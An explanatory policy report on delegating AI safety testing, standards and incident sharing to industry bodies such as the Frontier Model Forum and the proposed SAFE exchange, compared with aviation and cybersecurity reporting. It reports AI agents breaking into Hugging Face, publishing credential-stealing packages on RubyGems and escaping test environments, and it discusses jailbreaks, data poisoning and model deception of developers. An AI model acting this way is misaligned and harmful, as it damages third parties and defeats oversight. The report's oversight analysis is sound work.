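# Delegating AI safety testing, standards and incident sharing to industry associations

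## What can be delegated, and to what kind of body

An industry association is an organisation that the firms in an industry fund and govern to pursue their common interests. Governments have repeatedly left public tasks, such as inspecting nuclear plants and running training schemes, to these associations and similar industry bodies. Delegation here means that a public authority hands a task to a private body by law, by contract, or by choosing not to intervene while the private body does the work. In AI safety, the tasks that could be delegated are testing models, writing standards and sharing information about incidents. The firms involved are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

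When a company trains a new model, somebody has to test it for dangerous abilities, somebody has to decide what result counts as a pass, and somebody outside the company has to be told if the model later breaks into another firm's computers. As of late 2026, most testing still happens in-house, under frameworks that the developers wrote, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The developers' published policies promise outside testing only conditionally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as providing for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The European Union and several US states have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, but their wording doesn't make clear which events count.

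### Four jobs

Writing a standard means turning a word such as "safe" into criteria that a tester can apply. This mainly requires expertise, with little access to any particular model and no power over anyone, so a private body can do it fairly easily. But the expertise is limited. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that frontier assessment has no settled science: models soon reach the top of a benchmark, uncertainty in results goes unreported, and a certificate becomes outdated when the model changes. Whoever drafts the standard therefore has wide discretion, and Nguyen and colleagues would bar AI companies from funding the drafting.

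Testing against the standard takes expertise too, but access is the harder requirement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides the necessary evidence into upstream information, held by the developer (training methods, error data, safeguards, interviews with staff), and downstream information, held by the organisations that use the model (logs, complaints, records of human oversight). Often nobody collects the downstream information. A tester also has to keep secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would become a prime target for spies.

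OpenAI's recent programme gives an idea of how much access a developer will grant voluntarily. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 the company announced agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and promised them "deep access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to additional staff.

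Incident sharing covers two activities with different needs. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among peers, and it depends on confidentiality, since a firm that expects embarrassment or a lawsuit will keep quiet. Incident reporting is formal notice of an event to an authority, and it depends on a legal duty with a clear trigger. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require that physical injury or enormous damage has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the laws covered even the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face,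 a public platform for AI models. They object that a developer would often have to investigate an incident to find out whether it had to report it, although the purpose of a report is to start the investigation.

Punishing breaches requires the power to compel, which a private body has only in limited form. It can expel a member, publish its name, or fine it if the membership contract allows, but it cannot subpoena a company that never joined. A state can subpoena such a company, and it can also sue. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 incidents of "loss of control". The power to compel also supports the other jobs, because a tester whom the developer can shut out learns only what the developer chooses to show.

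Proposals differ on whether one organisation should hold several of these jobs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* would let private bodies develop standards, evaluations and audits together, under licences that a government agency grants and periodically reviews. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work so that those who set rules do not apply them, those who apply rules do not police themselves, and those who pay do not control the result. A combined body can adapt its tests as fast as it learns, but without close oversight it can also soften a standard that its own tests show members failing. Much therefore depends on the licensing agency's competence, yet the agency's limited expertise was a reason for delegating.

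### Five kinds of body

Very different organisations are described as "independent". They are better distinguished by who funds them, who governs them and who can overrule them than by their names.

| Body | Who funds it | Who governs it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade body | Member firms | Member firms | Nobody, apart from courts and competition authorities applying general law |
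| Self-regulatory organisation | Member firms, through fees | A board that mixes industry and public seats | A public regulator, where the law provides one |
| Formal standards body | Usually membership fees and sales of standards | Members and expert committees, often with many industry staff | Nobody within the process; legislators and regulators decide whether a standard has legal force |
| Independent verifier | Often the developer under test; in some proposals, a compulsory pooled fund | Its own board | A licensing authority, where one exists |
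| Public agency | Taxpayers, or fees that the law imposes on firms | Officials | Ministers, legislators and courts |

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade body through which developers already coordinate on safety practices, and *From Principles to Rules (2024)* classes its work as self-regulation. A self-regulatory organisation goes further by writing and enforcing rules for its members. The usual American example is FINRA, which oversees securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly considering it as a model for the authority described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Formal standards bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards are voluntary and based on consensus.

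An independent verifier is an organisation that checks a developer's safety claims and that developers do not control. Legislators have begun to give verifiers a legal role, but the rules differ between states. Kalkar and colleagues report that California's law of September 2026 lets a state agency designate verifiers but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois requires large developers to undergo an annual audit from 2028, but its law does not name an authority to approve the auditors.

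Public agencies have weaknesses too. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is nominally independent, but the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An agency's legal authority can also be weak in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead without them if they missed a deadline, so enforcing the requirement would depend on the agency having enough staff to finish on time.

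### The case for delegation

The argument for delegation starts from the fact that most people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build them or belong to the same small professional circle. Nguyen and colleagues describe this expertise as increasingly concentrated in the private sector. Pay helps keep it there, because an agency on a government salary scale has to compete for staff with some of the richest employers in the world. An industry-funded body can come closer to matching their salaries.

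Speed also matters, because rule-making is slower than AI development. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, by a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Access matters too, because developers hold the logs, the model versions and the failed experiments. They may show a peer or a contractor bound to secrecy what they would withhold from an agency that can prosecute them.

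Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, based a general scheme on such considerations. Government sets the outcomes it wants, and private regulators must demonstrate that their approach achieves those outcomes to get and keep a licence. They sell regulatory services to companies and compete to find better methods, while officials oversee them. The scheme needs measurable outcomes, such as road deaths, and there is no comparable data for catastrophes that have not happened. Hadfield and Clark also have independent regulators in mind, so their argument supports private regulation in general more than it supports an association of the regulated firms.

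The best argument for delegating to an industry association rests on its members' self-interest. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the large AI firms hostages of one another, because one company's accident could bring public anger and legal trouble on all of them. If that is right, each developer has a reason to want its rivals inspected, and would pay for inspectors whom it could not easily fool. This incentive holds only if the public would blame the whole industry for one firm's failure, and if each firm fears that blame more than falling behind in the race.

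### The case against

Credit ratings before 2008 are the standard warning about conflicts of interest. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if one withheld the top grade, so the agencies had reason to be lenient. Investors relied on the grades, which collapsed along with the housing market. A developer that picks and pays its own tester creates the same conflict. If all members of an association used the same testing body, they could not shop around for a lenient one, but that body would depend on them for its whole budget. FINRA addresses this problem by having public governors outnumber industry governors. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues report a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of their own.

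Funding is only one threat to evaluators' independence. Kalkar and colleagues cite work from the Center for Democracy & Technology on how closely evaluators and laboratory staff mix, sharing friends, careers and assumptions about which risks matter. Changing who pays evaluators would not remove these ties and shared assumptions, which would also affect testers who never took a developer's money.

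The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several large technology companies signed in September 2026, has weak sanctions. The signatories promised internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside auditors, and a board committee at each company to act on the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the pact "morally binding". The controls also do not appear to reach the wider AI industry. In any voluntary association, the developer most in need of inspection has the most reason to stay out, and expulsion, the heaviest penalty, releases a bad member from the rules.

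*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published before most of the present bodies and laws existed, argued that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, but that it could build the infrastructure that formal regulation later needs. How useful self-regulation is depends on the task. Expertise and speed matter most in drafting standards and exchanging technical lessons, where a private body's lack of power does the least harm, while conflicts of interest and the lack of sanctions do the most damage in testing and punishment.

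### Needs identification and targeting

Governments have often handed training, farm and research schemes to producer bodies, meaning organisations of the firms or farmers who make a product. These schemes provide two further tests for delegation. The first is needs identification, or finding out which problems a programme should address, and for whom. The second is targeting, that is, whether the programme then reaches the people or firms it was set up for. A scheme can do well on one and badly on the other. An employers' council, for example, might know exactly which skills its trade lacks and still spend the grant on workers whom the firms would have trained anyway.

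Applied to AI, the tests are whether a developers' body would look for the right dangers and whether its work would protect the right people. Kalkar and colleagues doubt the first. They criticise current laws and proposals, including a draft bill from Anthropic, for concentrating on catastrophe. Under that bill, government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They think this focus confuses whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should inform. Schools, hospitals and employers that use a model need to know how it behaves in their own setting. The criticism has some force, though Kalkar and colleagues work in the kind of evaluation they want more of. It is also fair to reply that complaints or existing sector rules may bring an ordinary malfunction to light, while a catastrophe cannot be undone.

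Targeting is harder in AI safety than in a training scheme, because most of the intended beneficiaries are outside the member firms. An employer who misjudges which skills to teach ends up short of skilled workers, and so bears part of the harm. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, the registry for software written in the Ruby language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the episode to the European regulator, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A programmer who relied on the registry may never have bought anything from OpenAI, and would have no vote in an association of AI developers and no membership to cancel. Such an association could fail the people it was meant to protect while its members remained satisfied and gave it no sign of a problem.

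### Questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare bodies as different as a brokers' regulator and a growers' cooperative.

- Who must join? A legal duty, a condition of doing business and a friendly invitation bring in different firms, and the last tends to miss the careless ones.
- Who pays, and can the payer stop? Companies can fund oversight without choosing the overseer. American pharmaceutical firms have paid fees towards the government's review of their drugs since 1992, and the law sets the obligation.
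- Who sees the results? The choice runs from the tested company alone to the whole public. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the developer free to redact sensitive material but not unfavourable findings.
- What does a breach cost? The answer may be a private letter, a fine, the loss of a licence or exclusion from the market, and a penalty that nobody has ever imposed deserves little weight.
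- Who can step in when the private body does nothing? A regulator with that ability is a public backstop. It needs a way to learn of the failure as well as the legal power to act. California's emergency-services office, for instance, receives incident reports under state law, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing in that law authorises it to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

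## The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues. Its *Our mission* page lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on severe risks to the public, chiefly from advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It says it does not lobby.

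### Members, board and money

Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the Forum under an operating board of member representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report* for the 2024 and 2025 financial years lists six board members, one from each member company. Four work in policy or public affairs. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director in its cloud business.

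In the launch text, now on the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page, the founders promised to set up an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" for outside advice. The promise was still on the Forum's *Our mission* page in September 2024, but the September 2026 version does not mention the board. Judging by its public documents, nobody outside the six companies has a formal say in what the Forum does.

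Member fees fund the organisation, which reported operating revenue of $2 million for 2024 and $3 million for 2025. Programmes took 55% of spending in one of those years and 61% in the other, so if spending roughly matched revenue, they cost less than $2 million a year. That can pay for expert meetings and technical reports, but probably not for a laboratory able to test every new frontier model. The annual report does not give the number of staff.

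To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and an intention to contribute. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The safety criterion gives membership some meaning, but it also excludes careless developers, even those that want to join.

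Chris Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that the Forum still had the same six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026), which leaves out several important developers. In July, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The four Forum members among them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) took the top four places, with grades from C+ to D+. Of the five non-members, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, each received a D-, while xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France failed.

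The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning non-profit, and one indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The index also omits Amazon and Microsoft. But if its ranking is even roughly right, a government that relied on the Forum would miss the developers that most need checking.

### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The Forum had spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tried out briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, notifying researchers at other firms about Anthropic's work on jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

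The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the identity of a suspected attacker, the method of attack or a technical sign of intrusion.
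- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a CBRN weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Suppose a member finds a prompt that makes several companies' models give advice on weapons. Because the agreement is voluntary, the member decides whether to share the prompt. If it does, only other member firms may receive it through this channel. That excludes governments, academics, other developers and platforms such as Hugging Face, although the Forum's founding mandate was to connect companies with governments and other interested parties. Members can still inform a government directly, and Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to American agencies.

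The Forum has published little about the safeguards on how companies use shared information. Its announcement referred to "necessary legal protections" and a scope limited to national security and public safety. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 added that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. Neither document explains what a company may do with information from a rival, how long it must keep that information secret, or what happens if it breaks the rules. As of June 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page linked to three documents about the scheme but not to the agreement itself.

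The categories also suit some events better than others. An outside attack on a model is clearly a threat, and a new jailbreak is clearly a vulnerability. When a developer's own agents escape a test and attack a third party, the event reveals a capability of concern, which a member could share. But other companies may learn the most from why the developer's containment failed, and none of the three categories specifically covers a firm's own mistakes. The Forum treats incident reporting and incident response as separate from this kind of sharing.

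### What the agreement has produced

According to the February 2026 update, members had shared information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said this had helped the companies' efforts to make their models safer. It had also used the information-sharing channel to prepare guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have either legitimate or harmful uses. It planned a pilot to extend voluntary sharing to non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

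The update contains no counts or outcomes that an outsider could check, such as how many warnings members exchanged, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. Some secrecy is necessary to keep working jailbreaks from attackers and to keep firms willing to share. The Forum could still publish a yearly total of warnings, or the number of flaws that members fixed after receiving one.

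The Future of Life Institute wrote in its late 2025 index that "details on implementation and use are unclear" for the agreement. In its July 2026 index, it took account of the February update but observed that the Forum had not specified which firms had shared information or what types of incident were involved. It printed the same paragraph about the agreement for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Outsiders cannot tell from public evidence whether a member shares everything or nothing. The institute found no information about sharing within the industry for xAI or Mistral.

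The most specific report of the channel in use concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, against the owner's terms. The commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, which relies on press coverage, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share methods of detecting distillation by Chinese developers. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the Forum's other work, which included an issue brief on distillation in February 2026. The companies have a safety reason to cooperate, because distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole explained to Congress. They also have a commercial reason, because distillation lets a competitor copy an expensive product cheaply. The example therefore shows that rivals will cooperate against a shared opponent, but it is weaker evidence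 that they would tell one another about their own embarrassing failures.

In the same testimony, Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when an agency might have to disclose information that a company had volunteered. He said he was informing the debate, not advocating particular policies, but his advice favours his own organisation. It would be more persuasive if legislators could see what the Forum's channel had achieved.

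### Standards: the biosafety threshold

By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The technical reports are about implementing frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will look for and how it will respond if it finds them. The reports cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessments and advanced cyber risks.

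The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the thresholds in its members' frameworks. A threshold is the point at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum found that the frameworks used slight variations on one idea, which it called "non-expert uplift". A model crosses the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

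The brief therefore gives members a common question and some guidance on answering it. It advises developers to combine several evaluations, because a single test is unlikely to settle the question. They should check whether the model does significantly better than other resources at particular tasks, including acquiring materials, troubleshooting a weapon's design, and carrying out biological research autonomously. The Forum also warns that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker needs a laboratory and materials as well.

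It leaves each company to decide what "significantly" means. The Forum concedes that this ambiguity makes companies' safety benchmarks harder to compare. As of May 2025, the companies' thresholds also differed in which people they covered, what the model was compared with, and which harmful result they addressed.

| Company | Who receives the help | Compared with what | Result that the company fears |
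|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliable production and deployment of a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources as of 2023 | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not specified in the brief | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |
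| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Research or tools now available | Success at complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor, at the "critical" level | Not specified in the brief | Development and delivery of a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creation of a known biological or chemical threat |

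The choice of baseline can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that a new model helps a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did, but only slightly more than the tools anyone can use today. It could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. The Forum sees drawbacks in both approaches, and its brief doesn't settle which to use. If the baseline moves with the technology, each new model may seem to add little danger while the total grows. A fixed baseline may become too inflexible as the surrounding risks change.

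The Forum derived the threshold from what its members had already written, so none of them had to tighten its policy to match the threshold. The common vocabulary still helps outsiders see where the policies differ, and the brief sets them side by side. But a regulator could not use the text as a pass mark without first deciding on the baseline, the amount of uplift and the required response.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on publishing the results of biological evaluations leaves similar discretion. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into three levels. The research question, general methods and main findings should normally be public. Detailed threat models and methods should go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, while specific vulnerabilities and training data should stay private. The recommendations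 are "general rather than absolute". Four of the 11 items in the public tier, including the main findings and the identity of the models tested, may move out of it depending on the results.

There is a good reason for this flexibility. Announcing that a particular model gives excellent advice on viruses would attract people who want to misuse it. But the public may also learn the least about the most worrying results. If a model crosses a threshold, the Forum would allow researchers to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend a ban on redacting unfavourable findings, but the tiers include no similar rule.

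Some of this work may feed into formal standards. Meserole told Congress about a project on frontier AI risks at INCITS, an American committee for information-technology standards. The Forum does not enforce what it publishes. Its mandates do not include testing members' models or disciplining members, and its publications list contains no test results for a named company's model, no sanctions and no compliance reports. Membership requires a safety record, so the Forum could in principle sanction a company by expelling it if its record deteriorated, but it has not published a procedure for doing so.

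### Grants for safety research

The Forum's clearest contribution to testing is funding. Its founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum describes it as a $12 million initiative. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive AI behaviour. A second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

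One grant went to SecureBio for the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. Another grant went to Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It was withholding the prompts until a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. Tests like these are useful even to people who distrust the Forum, because an independent verifier or a government agency can run them without the developers' help.

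The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, originally managed the fund. In June 2025 it announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum, whose members are the companies being tested, now directs the remaining money for research on how to test them. The published grants do not suggest that it has avoided awkward subjects, but an independent manager offered more protection against that.

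### After the incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was an obvious occasion for an industry safety body to act. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that industry executives publicly called on OpenAI to explain what had happened, and that the company promised a technical report once its review was complete. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that OpenAI then brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to check its findings and publish their own assessments. OpenAI thus chose its own outside reviewers, and the Forum had no visible part in the review.

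By 10 September the Forum's *Publications* page still listed no statement on the incident. Its newest entry was a 31 July issue brief on AI agents and biological tools. Members may have exchanged lessons in private, as the agreement allows, but outsiders cannot tell. Coleman also relayed reports that Meta's frontier model and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had escaped their test environments. Meta could receive a warning through the Forum's channel, but the developer of Kimi K3 could not because it is not a member.

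The Forum did publish a new proposal that autumn, a framework for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. An assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. This is more precise than the biosafety threshold, but the baseline again changes as existing tools improve, because a jailbreak scores zero for capability if they already offer as much. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. The framework rates the ways people defeat a model's safeguards, whereas at Hugging Face the agents exceeded their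 limits during the developer's own evaluation.

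## Sharing AI incidents: the SAFE proposal and its models in aviation and cybersecurity

The Frontier Model Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The paper distinguishes information sharing among peers, incident reporting to an authority, and incident response. Incident response means containing an event while it is still going on, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams usually lead this work. An agency may receive a report on time but have nobody able to act on it, so the Forum advises building the capacity to respond alongside any duty to report.

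Near misses, events in which an AI system almost caused harm, are the hardest to assign to either voluntary or mandatory reporting. The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better. It argues that a broad legal duty would make serious reports harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies would share less with their peers if sharing could trigger the duty. It also wants the companies subject to the duty, including its own members, to help define it. Those members would benefit from a narrow definition. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, start from a wider definition of an incident as an event that "did or could have caused harm".

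### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The chip maker Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, and it soon had more than 120 member organisations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors to the draft included people from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face itself.

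Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that members would have to report: an AI system entering or exploiting somebody else's system without permission, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live system after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation would not remove the duty to report, which closes a loophole, since several of the summer's incidents began as tests. Members would also have to keep evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it held.

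The Linux Foundation's announcement promises "timely notification" but sets no deadlines. Those come from the draft itself, and the two news reports that give them, by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, agree on the four business days and the 30 days:

- The member tells affected organisations as soon as possible, and tells customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- SAFE receives a first, confidential report within four business days.
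- The public receives a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
- The member reports on its repairs within 90 days.

The exception for legal constraints could delay the public report indefinitely, because a company that expects a lawsuit can nearly always find a legal reason to wait.

SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them. The exchange might also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for anyone to use. That would share information much more widely than the Forum's agreement, which gives it only to members and lets them use it only for safety and security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says existing channels for software flaws don't suit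 agent incidents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent uses access it should never have had. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary but fails to cross it never makes the news.

The draft would open SAFE to developers, companies that deploy models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". No single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings, but the announcement leaves open who would choose the governors and who would pay the analysts. SAFE is also not meant to assign blame or enforce rules, so a member that kept an incident quiet would apparently risk little more than its reputation.

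A member that did report would have no safe harbour (a legal promise that the information will not be used against it). Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing, but those teams mostly share information about attacks by outsiders. A SAFE report would often describe damage that the reporting company's own product had done to somebody else, and a court could order SAFE to hand over the report.

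SAFE was still a draft in September. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) called the exchange "proposed", and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. Nvidia transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, so that no single vendor would steer it, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*.

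The missing members are a bigger problem than the timetable. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that the alliance's October list included Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused the incidents that prompted the proposal. Nvidia's Mark Weatherford replied that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He also said Nvidia wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" about new laws, which suggests the alliance is partly an attempt to influence regulation.

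The absent developers do not object to the Linux Foundation itself, since Techzine lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the backers of Akrites, the foundation's project for repairing flaws in important open-source software. They may find it easier to share information about flaws in common software than about failures in their own models, or some may dislike an alliance that Nvidia founded to promote open models.

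### Aviation: confidential reports to an agency that cannot punish

The Linux Foundation and Nvidia both cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as the model for SAFE. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the harness, the software through which an agent acts, would serve as the flight recorder. This conflates two aviation systems, since NASA's analysts work mainly from written accounts by people who saw something go wrong, while accident investigators and airlines' own monitoring programmes use flight recorder data.

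The NASA system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power over pilots or airlines.

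A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of an event. Analysts read it and may call the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying information and return a dated slip to the reporter as proof of filing. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can correct it. Many of the anonymised accounts go into a public database. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million since 1976.

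The dated slip matters because it can spare the reporter a penalty. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation by another route, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification.
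- The reporter had no other violation on record in the previous five years.
- The reporter filed within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

Since 2007 airlines have also pooled data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. More than 40 carriers, which together operate nearly all American airline flights, contribute information from routine flights and voluntary crew reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole but cannot look up a named rival's data. The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data to punish anyone.

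Neither programme can make anyone act on its findings. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, later found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times in a little over three years. The FAA had data on these encounters but had not acted on the pattern.

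Aviation's voluntary reporting also depends on compulsory reporting. American airlines must notify the Safety Board immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even when nobody is hurt. The board does not regulate airlines, and it publishes its conclusions. NASA passes on any accident report it receives with the reporter's identity included. SAFE adopts the confidential part of this arrangement, but not the immunity, the public recipient or the independent investigator. NASA's reports also come from individuals, who may describe something their employer would prefer to keep quiet, whereas SAFE's deadlines and duties apply mainly to organisations.

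### Cybersecurity: many members, fewer contributors

SAFE more closely resembles the information sharing and analysis centres that American industries began to set up after a 1998 presidential directive. Each centre serves a sector, such as banking, electricity or health care. A member that detects an attack can send in technical details, such as the address it came from or a fingerprint of the malicious file. Analysts check the details and pass them to other members, often without naming the victim. The banks' centre, founded in 1999, has about 5,000 member firms in more than 70 countries.

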